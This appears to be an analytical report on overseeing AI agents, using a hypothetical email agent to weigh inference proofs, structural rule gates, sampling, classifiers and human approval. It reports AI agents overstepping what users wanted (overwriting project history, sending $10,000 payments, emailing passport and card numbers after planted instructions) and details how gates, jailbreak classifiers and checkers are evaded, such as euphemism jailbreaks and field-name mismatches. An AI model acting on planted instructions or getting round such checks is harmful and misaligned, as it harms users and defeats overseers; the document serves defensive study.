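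Some designs are faster but give a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method's security depends both on cryptography and on how easily different models' internal values can be told apart.

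#### Proving a sample in the background

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, keeps the provider's normal serving software and proves only parts of each calculation. It works as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule.
2. The normal server answers the request while additional software copies intermediate values.
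3. After the answer is complete, a background program commits to the copied values.
4. A hash that depends on this commitment and the answer selects which pieces of the calculation to check, so the provider can't pick them itself.
5. The program proves that each selected piece agrees with the committed weights, within the limits of rounding error.

If a fraction s of the calculation is wrong, one random check misses it with probability 1 − s, and k checks all miss it with probability

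`(1 − s)^k`

When half the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 checks all miss the error is 2^−105. Song needs this many checks because a provider could repeat the commitment with fresh random values until the hash selected only correct pieces. Even after 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of success would be at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or about one in two trillion.

The system samples separately from input processing, answer calculation, and token selection, for a total of 315 checks by default. Lowering the tolerance means the proof requires more computation.

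| Share of bad computation or tokens that can pass | Checks per answer | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default is so lenient that a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this level to catch cost-cutting such as quantization or a cheaper model, which affects most of the calculation, and states that the system isn't meant to stop small changes to the text. That is a serious omission for the company with the email agent, because changing only the recipient's address or one account number would alter just a few tokens, far below even the 10% threshold.

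Song's main timing test used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters and a lighter version of the protocol, with 153 checks and a random seed from an outside party. The proof took 450 seconds on the graphics processor, and the whole job took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the 5.5 seconds the model took to answer. A customer could check the result in about 11 seconds. An earlier version with all 315 checks took 3,878 seconds on a smaller processor, roughly 1,000 times as long as the model took to answer.

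These times don't delay the user, but someone has to pay for the computing. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which at 103 times the normal cost would roughly double the provider's total. Random proofs would catch a provider that routinely used the wrong model, but they would probably miss the one email a customer complains about. The provider could prove that answer later only if it had kept the intermediate values and agreed to do so.

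Copying those values can also slow the server down, so the proof runs in the background but the recording it depends on does so only partly. Song's first version cut the token generation rate by 53 to 85%. A later version, which copies the data without making the server wait, reduced total throughput by 1.2 to 13.1% in six tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. Only one of those tests met the target of 3% or less.

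In a test of 14 cases with fewer checks, the verifier accepted the honest answer and rejected 13 forged or altered ones, including answers from a 4-bit version of the model. This is encouraging evidence that the software works, but the test used a model hundreds of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

### What customers of closed models can do alone

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs could let customers who don't have the weights confirm that the stated model produced an output, but only if the provider cooperates. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, according to Ticong. Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can only study the answers.

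In Model Equality Testing, the customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted source of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. This test needs only the text of the answers. Another method ranks each of the service's tokens by its probability under a local reference model, so the customer needs access to that model's probabilities.

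Customers of a closed model often have no second, trusted source for its answers. They can save a large set of answers when they approve the model and compare later answers with it. A clear difference would show that the service had changed since then, but not whether the provider had swapped the model, edited a hidden instruction or introduced a bug. If the service was already running the wrong model on the day of approval, customers would be using that model's answers as the reference.

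The tests also miss partial substitution. Song cites research in which model equality testing failed when the provider replaced the model for 20% of requests or fewer, as a provider might do at busy times. Karvonen and colleagues report that the ranking test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. That test also used about 100 reference answers for each prompt, while Token-DiFR needs one pass over each answer.

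Simple statistics are easy to manipulate as well. One common measure is how unlikely the service's text is, on average, under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until this average matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance. Even a perfect statistical test would describe only the service's answers in general, so the company couldn't use it to establish which model wrote the disputed email.

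### When origin is the question, and when it isn't

For some failures, a company mostly needs to know which model produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some of the served versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of tool calling. A company that evaluated its agent with the reference version, but served customers through one of these providers, would have learned little about the agent its customers were using. Outside evaluators have the same problem when they need to confirm that the public receives the model they tested.

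The fault can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It went unnoticed for weeks. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Attestation could have confirmed that the server was running Anthropic's approved software, but that software contained the bug. Replay on a separate, correct implementation would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, because the provider's tokens would have scored worse than the verifier's. A verifier running the same faulty code would have found no mismatch.

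If a proof covers every token and confirms that the approved model wrote the email with the approved settings, the company can rule out a substituted model. That does not resolve the complaint, because the email still contains another customer's balance. Ticong writes more generally that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task need separate evaluation. A correctly run model can also misstate the customer's own balance, and all four methods would accept that answer because they compare the output only with the model's calculation, not with the customer's account.

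## Which rules can be checked without judging what an output means

Suppose the company with the email agent has a complete, unaltered record that adds little overhead and names the right model, which satisfies the first four premises. Premise 5 is that such a record is oversight. Oversight includes judging what the agent did against a standard, and software that doesn't assess meaning can do this only if the standard doesn't depend on meaning. Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on whether the company's rules concern what the agent's outputs mean.

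### Ten rules for the email agent

Structural rules can be checked from recorded fields alone, such as the tool, recipient, amount or time, while semantic rules depend on what the content means. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem which semantic rules software could check from a record, and how elaborate that record would have to be.

The table sorts ten rules that the company might adopt.

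| Rule | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Every external email with an attachment needs a grant for that recipient and attachment | Structural | Recipient, attachment hash, list of grants |
| The agent may read customer files but not change them | Structural | Tool name |
| The agent sends at most 50 external emails an hour | Structural | Recipient and time |
| Refunds over $500 need a manager's approval | Structural | Amount and approver's role |
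| The agent opens only the file of the customer the task concerns | Structural, if the task includes a customer number | Two customer numbers |
| Text from customer files goes only to a model on the company's own servers | Structural, if the text has a label showing its source | Label and destination |
| No email contains a social security number | Hard case | A scan for a pattern of digits |
| No customer data leaves the company | Hard case | Partly which files the agent opened and what it sent afterwards |
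| Emails disclose nothing confidential | Semantic | The text, and what the recipient is entitled to know |
| The summary doesn't mislead the customer | Semantic | The text, and the facts of the account |

The rules about customer numbers and labels work only if somebody fills in those fields. If the employee types "the customer who rang about the flood", someone has to work out who that is before software can compare file numbers.

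The rule "No customer data leaves the company" can't be applied literally, because the agent's job includes sending customers their account summaries, which are customer data. The company presumably means that nobody should receive data they aren't entitled to, which is a semantic rule. It can approximate this with a structural rule, such as Nian and colleagues' example that no external network call may follow access to a certain class of data unless the data has been sanitized. But that rule would stop the agent from confirming a meeting with a supplier after opening a customer's file. It would also miss customer details that the employee pasted into the request, because the agent opened no file. And although a log can record that a sanitizing program ran, it can't establish that the program removed everything that could identify the customer.

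Listing the ways data can leave also requires care. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes classifying 69 agent tools by hand. Forty-four only read the user's own data, and 24 write something or act on the outside world. The remaining tool fetches web pages, and the address it requests can carry data out, even though fetching a page looks harmless.

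More expressive rule languages increase the number of rules that can be checked without judging meaning, but some rules still require that judgment. *Sapien* (2026) presents a language for rules about whole sequences of tool calls, which can compare values from different steps. For conditions that depend on meaning, *Sapien* still asks a language model a question in ordinary English. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed mechanisms for rules with a concrete definition, and leaves fuzzy ones, such as a ban on sycophancy, to methods that work only some of the time.

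### When the record lacks a field

A structural rule can still be impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a structural rule: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that the verdict is undecidable if a field the rule requires is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, since a verdict of comply or violate needs all the required fields.

The paper says this isn't a deep result, but it has large consequences. If the company logs a million emails without their recipients, it can't check a rule about external recipients for any of them, and logging more emails the same way won't help. The definition is slightly too strict, though, because an entry showing that an email had no attachment is enough to establish that the email complies with the grant rule, even if the recipient is missing.

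Many agents don't log the necessary fields. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 40% of the agent harnesses it surveyed kept no explicit record of security events, and only 20% kept structured records with details such as the user's identity. Standards may not fix this. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a company could follow it exactly and still be unable to check its grant rule from the log.

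A gate must either send or block an email, even when missing information would lead an auditor to answer "undecidable". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules, which a language model drafts from a written policy. Under the rule "block unless the user has confirmed", the gate blocks a call if the confirmation is missing, but under "block when the recipient is unknown", it allows a call if the recipient field is missing.

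One version of the gate failed for this reason. Its rule for unknown recipients looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients", so the rule never fired. Similar mismatches disabled most of the rule's links to other tools in the same simulated office. With this gate, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of tests there, compared with 7.3% without a gate. Yu and colleagues later added a simple comparison of field names that finds such errors before the gate is used.

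### Four emails in March

Zhao's teaching case illustrates the three verdicts. The company states that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check because it names no policy, period or records. Zhao narrows this to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7, the grant rule described earlier. The evidence comes from the logs of the agent, the grant server and the mail gateway.

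| Email | Agent's log | Grant server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered at 10:02:15 with a matching hash | Complies |
| tx-23 | A click on "confirm", but no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Delivered to a press address | Violates |
| tx-31 | No grant and no identifier to match it with other records | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
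| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Even without tx-23, which contradicts the claim by itself, the claim would lack support, because two emails would remain unresolved.

Zhao treats the lost log behind tx-31 as a separate record-keeping failure, not a violation of P-7. A company that finds this too lenient could change the policy to require a surviving record of each grant. The email would then violate the policy, but the company would be penalising a lost file rather than an unapproved email.

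For the fourth email, the missing fact is who used the shared account, since the rule covers only the agent's emails.

### A click on "confirm" and a grant

The verdict on tx-23 holds even though someone apparently approved the email, because the log can't establish whether the screen displayed the logged address and attachment when the employee clicked. The log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, next to the press address and the attachment's hash, but the agent's own software wrote all of these fields. If the agent had changed the attachment a second after the click, the record of the click would look the same.

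A grant ties the approval to one action by recording the approved recipient and attachment hash on a separate server. If the agent then substitutes another file or address, the mail gateway's delivery record won't match the grant. Under the draft standard Zhao cites, local confirmations likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so an employee can approve them together without extra clicks.

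Even a rule requiring confirmation can be interpreted in different ways. If an agent announces three changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the customer may have confirmed one change or all three. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, 66.3% of an agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed its own "yes", but 36.8% did if one "yes" covered the announced batch. Software can apply either interpretation without judging meaning, but a person has to decide which one is correct.

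### Two emails with the same fields

Suppose the company has every field its structural rules need. There is still a limit to what those rules can do.

1. A structural rule takes certain fields as input and returns a decision, such as allow or block.
2. Suppose a harmful email and a harmless one have the same value in every field the rule reads.
3. The rule then has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same decision.
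4. If it allows both, the harmful email goes out. If it blocks both, the harmless one doesn't. It is wrong about one of them either way.

For example, suppose an employee asks the agent to compare accounts 4471 and 5820 and then email the first customer a summary. The email could give the balance of either account 4471 or account 5820, and the tools, files, recipient and permissions would be the same. Both emails would be fully recorded, so this argument, unlike the earlier one about identical logs, doesn't depend on a missing entry.

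Logging more fields can separate more cases. For example, if the agent had no reason to open file 5820, a rule about opened files would catch many mix-ups before the agent wrote anything. The limit therefore matters more in jobs where harmful and harmless actions often look alike.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection). Most of the gate's rules checked whether the user had named the recipient, channel or other target of the action. The banking rules also allowed payees from the account's history. The table gives results for an agent running on a small open model.

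| Simulated setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In banking, the user usually names the payee or has paid them before, so the rule seldom blocks a legitimate payment. On Slack, a colleague may ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. An earlier, looser set of rules let 14.3% of the attacks through and let the agent complete 57.1% of ordinary tasks. Tightening the rules stopped all the attacks but blocked more ordinary tasks, as expected from the argument.

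The gate also failed to stop some attacks. In one travel test with a different model, the agent followed an attacker's instructions and emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The rule allowed the email because the user had named the address, and the written policy didn't forbid it either. In four of the five travel attacks that succeeded with the first model, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, so the gate had no tool call to check.

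A rule can also seem to check meaning while testing something much simpler. The policy barred the agent from making changes the user hadn't asked for. The gate enforced this partly by checking the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It let an attacker's calendar entry through because the user had asked for an unrelated email, and it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on its list.

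### Comparing hashes with a list

One objection to the argument about shared fields is that emails with different texts have different hashes. A rule that reads the hash can therefore tell them apart, and computing a hash requires no understanding of the text.

A hash doesn't indicate whether an email is harmful, so the rule needs a list of hashes that somebody has already sorted into allowed and forbidden. Such lists work well for things that stay the same. The grant server holds a list of approved attachments, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends that a gateway record a hash of each tool's description at approval, so that later changes can be detected. A company could also list the hashes of its most sensitive documents and block any email with one of those documents attached.

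However, the agent writes a new email each time, so the email's hash will almost never be on a list of approved texts. Someone could read each draft and add its hash to the list, but then that person is judging the content, and the hash only ensures that the approved text is the one sent.

An exact match fails if a single character changes. A gateway that allows only approved files will block the altered file, which is inconvenient but safe, as in the earlier example of the corrected comma. But if the gateway uses a list of forbidden files, it lets the altered file through, so anyone can leak a listed document by adding a space to it.

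### What enforcement at the tool call achieves

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, their Aegis gateway blocked all 48 attacks before they took effect. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing "OR", a word that also appears in a common attack on databases.

Aegis's results don't come from structural rules alone, because it also filters calls by scanning their text for 22 patterns of risk. In one published example, it holds an email containing a social security number until a person decides whether to send it. The pattern matches digits separated by hyphens, so it would miss the same number written with spaces. It also can't distinguish the recipient's number from another customer's, so the reviewer has to judge that.

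The perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would protect the email agent. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from documented techniques, and most involved malicious database queries, system commands, file paths or instructions. Two involved sending data out, and none were in the separate category for leaks of personal data. The researchers acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. In *Governed MCP*, a simple text-pattern filter working alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. The two tests used different attacks, which can greatly affect the scores, so the gap doesn't show that Aegis is better.

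False alarms may also delay the agent more than the scanning does. At a rate of 1.2%, the 2,000-call task would include 24 of them. Aegis can pause an agent for up to five minutes to wait for a reviewer. If all 24 calls waited that long, the agent would lose two hours, compared with 17 seconds for the scanning.

Yu and colleagues' tests on simulated customer service are better evidence for structural rules, because their gate uses the fields of tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts. The researchers used a separate set of handwritten rules to measure how many of the agent's changes to bookings or orders broke the policy.

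| Setting | Changes that broke the policy, without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent made far fewer changes without completing fewer tasks. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, because a forbidden change often spoils the task and a refusal gives the agent a chance to try something else. There was no clear change in retail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks on tool arguments and database records can raise task success as well as compliance.

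Most of the refused calls in both settings lacked the customer's confirmation. Software can check this kind of rule even when a model fails to follow it. The agent ran on a model with only 26 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably break fewer rules without a gate. The company behind the gate ran the tests and has published the rules but not the code. The percentages cover only the parts of each policy that the handwritten rules express.

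### Do permissions, spending limits and routing rules count as oversight?

There is a good case that such checks provide oversight. A gateway with a spending limit compares each payment with a limit that a person chose and blocks it if it is too large. The comparison is only arithmetic, but the gateway acts before any harm occurs, which ISACA's article treats as the test of real governance. The article also lists the option of letting a task continue with narrower access, for example by masking fields in a document. If the agent never receives the other customer's balance, it can't disclose it, and no one has to read the email to make sure.

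Limits can help even when the rules can't identify the bad action. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, attackers got one agent to send four payments of $10,000 when the simulated user had only asked a question. The gate allowed all four because the user had paid the recipient before. A limit of $1,000 a day would have stopped them without anyone having to identify why they were wrong. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends rate limits for similar reasons. It also suggests giving the agent a way to propose any change it could otherwise make directly, so that people can review or reverse it.

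The case against these controls begins with how little they cover. Permission to use the email tool applies to every email, whatever it says, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that harm usually comes from what the agent passes to a tool rather than which tool it uses. The company could enforce all six structural rules in the table above and still send one customer another customer's balance, because its permissions don't control whose balance an email contains.

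"Without filtering" is also not quite accurate, because a gate that blocks an email filters actions even if it never reads the text. The Slack agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, which shows that structural rules can interfere with work as much as any content filter.

Both sides have a point, and most of the disagreement disappears once the standard is specified. A spending limit provides oversight of spending if someone chose the limit and can change it. A routing rule provides oversight of where data goes, to the extent that the labels are correct. Neither provides oversight of what an email discloses. In both cases the gate blocks the action, so even these examples don't support Premise 5 as stated, which attributes oversight to the record alone.

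Someone also has to check the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing systems typically have a language model translate ordinary language into formal rules without anyone validating the result. When Yu and colleagues had a model draft rules from the airline policy, 37% of the drafts had structural defects. A draft for the retail agent blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. Software can detect that kind of fault, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be the wrong rule.

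Every automatic check missed one mistake in the airline rules. The policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights, but elsewhere it lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The gate's rule blocked both. When Yu and colleagues compared the gate's refusals with their separate handwritten rules, the two agreed on all 228 because the handwritten rules contained the same mistake. The wrongful refusals were discovered only when a language model reviewed a sample against the full policy and the conversations.

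## Who reads the outputs, and what reading costs

Semantic rules, such as a ban on disclosing anything confidential, need a reader, meaning a person or a model that judges what the email says. Without one, premise 5 is false for those rules. The company can still choose when the reader checks emails and how many to check, and both choices greatly affect how much delay and work the reading adds.

### Before delivery, soon after, or after a complaint

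Suppose the email agent works eight hours a day and sends 50 emails an hour, the most the company's rules allow. A reader needs two minutes for each email. One morning, a software update makes the agent quote the previous customer's balance in every email.

| When someone reads | Added wait per email | Reading time per day | Faulty emails sent before anyone can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every email, before delivery | At least 2 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | None, if the reader notices |
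| Every email, half an hour after delivery | None | 13 hours 20 minutes | About 25 |
| One email in ten, half an hour after delivery | None | 1 hour 20 minutes | About 35 |
| Only after a complaint, six weeks later | None | Almost none until then | About 12,000 |

So many faulty emails would probably bring a complaint sooner than six weeks, but a subtler mistake could easily last that long.

Reading every output after delivery removes the wait, but it takes as many hours as reading them all before delivery (rows 1 and 2). Reading only a sample saves a lot of time. This does little extra harm when a fault repeats, because the tenth email shows the same mistake as the first. But a sample will probably miss a mistake that happens once, and a reader who does find it can't unsend the email.

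Late review therefore suits errors that the company can undo. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works partly on this principle. In its "auto mode", a model checks risky actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may edit files inside the user's project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes later. Commands that could delete shared data or send files to an outside site go to the checking model first.

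If a model deletes a company's database and a reader finds the deletion the next day, the company loses only a day of data if it has a backup from the night before the deletion. If there is no backup, the reader can only confirm the loss. Nobody can recall a leaked file either, although the damage depends on what was in it. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make a customer's leaked medical history private again.

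One advantage of waiting for complaints is that the people affected do the first reading, so reviewers don't have to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to use this at OpenAI. Reasoning models search real conversations for user responses that suggest the model did something wrong, then try to diagnose the fault. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But it relies on the user noticing the problem, and the person harmed may not be the user. If the agent emails one customer's balance to another, the first customer never sees the email and doesn't know to complain.

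### How large a sample has to be

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of outputs, a random sample of n outputs contains no example of it with probability

`(1 − p)^n`

For a fault in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, this probability falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The company therefore has to review about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of sampling at least one fault, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If the reader misses half of the faults, each review finds one with a probability of only 1 in 2,000, and the company needs about 6,000 reviews, or 200 hours. A convenient approximation is

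`reviews needed ≈ 3 / (fault rate × share of faults the reader notices)`

If those 3,000 reviews reveal nothing, and the reader is reliable, the company can be fairly confident that the fault is rarer than 1 in 1,000. A service with a million outputs a day could still produce nearly 1,000 faults daily, and the sample would contain about three of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often something goes wrong, but it is unlikely to stop any particular case. The sample should also come from real work, since models may behave differently when an input looks like a test.

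A good log can greatly reduce the reading that sampling requires. Suppose 5% of emails come from tasks in which the agent opened two customers' files, and 80% of mixed-up balances occur in those emails. The overall fault rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the rate within this group is 16 in 1,000. Reviewing about 190 emails from the group therefore gives the same 95% chance of finding an example, and takes a little over six hours instead of 100. Software can identify the group by the recorded file numbers, without judging any text.

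The saving depends on the company being right about where the faults are. Some faults will occur in the other 95% of emails, so it makes sense to sample a few of those too. A company that doesn't log which files the agent opened can't narrow the search this way.

### When nearly every alarm is false

To find individual bad outputs, the company has to check every output, and at a million a day only a model can do that. Suppose 100 of the million are bad, and the checking model flags 90% of the bad ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

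1. Among the 100 bad outputs, it flags 90 and misses 10.
2. Among the 999,900 good outputs, it flags 9,999.
3. The total is 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real. That is about one in 112.
4. At two minutes per alert, people need about 336 hours to check a single day's alerts.

This would take 42 people an eight-hour day. Although the model wrongly flags only a small share of good outputs, these errors make up most of its alerts because good outputs outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to one.

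Perfect recall would add only ten alerts, so the workload would barely change. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to about 1,090 alerts and 36 hours of reading. The false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal to a company that reads its alerts by hand, though a vendor may emphasize it less than the share of attacks its product catches.

Screening out good outputs before they reach the model would also reduce false alarms. If structural rules or recorded fields can safely exclude 90% of the traffic, the same model raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. However, the model won't check any bad outputs that are excluded by mistake.

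### What automatic readers cost

The computing needed to have a model read every output has fallen quickly. The best-documented example is Anthropic's classifiers against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000.

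*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Anthropic paid people to look for vulnerabilities through attacks. A vulnerability is "high-risk" if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk holes per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
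|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which reads prompt and answer separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The second design takes more compute because a larger model has to follow the whole exchange, but it catches answers that look harmless on their own. For example, attackers had learned to have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which a reader can only decode after seeing the prompt.

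Most of the later reduction in compute comes from using a probe to check the easy cases. A probe is a weighted sum of activations that the main model computes anyway. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate model. The probe checks every answer as the model writes it and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

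The newest design adds about 0.8% to the cost of running the model, if the previous generation in this comparison also added 23.7%. That is strong evidence that judging every output need not be expensive. The security figures are less certain, since the last one rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

However, the company with the email agent can't simply adopt this design. Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a customer of a closed model depends on the provider for one. These classifiers also detect one narrow kind of content, for which Anthropic had large amounts of training data and thousands of recorded attacks. Nobody has comparable data on which account balances belong in which customer's email.

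#### Models that check an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode also checks in two stages, but it checks actions instead of answers. The checking model first gives a yes-or-no verdict on each risky tool call, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasons at length only about the calls it marked for blocking. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

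| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the 2,000-call task, the first verdict would block about 170 harmless calls, and the second would release all but eight of them. Those eight would probably delay the agent little, because a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms are much less of a burden when software handles them than when a person spends two minutes on each.

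The second stage also releases some of the dangerous calls. With only 52 cases, the true share that gets through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwriting the project's history. This is the same difficulty as deciding how many changes a customer's single "yes" covers, except that here a model decides afresh each time.

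Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that auto mode may have a "small" effect on tokens, cost and delay. The company has since stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the extra tokens. This suggests that the amounts are modest, although a provider may also absorb a larger cost to win customers.

The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps a manipulated agent from persuading the checker, and it keeps instructions that attackers plant in files from reaching it. But the email agent's checker would see the email without seeing the customer file. It could detect that an email was going to a strange address, but not that the balance in it belonged to someone else. To catch that error, the company needs a checker that also sees the file, and such a checker is easier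 to manipulate.

### How carefully people read permission requests

Many companies would prefer a person to make such decisions, but the evidence on how well people do this is discouraging when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% earlier. Most requests are harmless, so users could approve nearly all of them and still stop the few harmful ones, which is what matters.

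Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more approval requests they get.

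Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Another cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it. Some testers may also have been in a hurry or not understood the command, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Real users may do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer may look harder at a command that could delete months of work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate careful review.

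The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total stopped from auto mode's 937 to 943. A company that adds human approval to an automatic check may therefore gain very little safety for the attention required.

People might pay more attention to an agent's requests if there were fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests about single actions. The higher rate for plans shows that people often read them before answering, which is at odds with the claim on the European Commission's forum that no human review can catch a confident AI's errors. It doesn't measure how much harm people prevent, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

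People also turn off permission requests when they come too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. A log would show that the user had permitted each of those commands, even though the user wasn't asked about each one.

These findings make the earlier calculation about alarms look optimistic, because it assumed that people would correctly sort all 10,089 alerts. If they recognised real ones as rarely as the testers did, they would find about 12 of the 90 real alerts. People whose job is to look for problems would probably do better, but with 111 false alarms for every real one, their attention may decline as it does over a long series of permission requests.

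### What a reader can tell from an agent's record

Someone who reviews outputs after the fact has more time and usually sees a whole record instead of a single command. Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 alterations by comparing harness records with an outside ledger, and they also measured how well readers do with the record alone. They gave three models the records of coding tasks, along with the output of the failed test and the final code changes, and asked what had gone wrong. Separately, they asked the models and a panel of twenty people whether someone had altered the record.

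| Reader | Runs in which the reader named the fault | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority vote | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% |

(Five different people, not the panel of twenty, named the faults, reading one record for each of the 14 tasks.)

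Without the record, the models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs, even though they had the final code. This is good evidence for the weak conclusion that recording supports evaluation, since a reader with a log understands far more about a failure than one who sees only the result.

The models were much worse at judging how well the record supported their answers. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages they relied on and label each as either the agent's own words or firmer evidence, such as tool output. Gemini labelled about 96% of its quotations as firmer evidence, but the researchers' software labelled only 41% that way. The figures were about 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and about 87% and 69% for Claude. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material.

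For the email agent, this would mean a reviewer reporting that the record proves the agent checked the recipient's address, when the record contains only the agent's statement that it did. The agent may have checked the address, but a company that relied on the reviewer's report in a dispute would be presenting the agent's own statement as proof.

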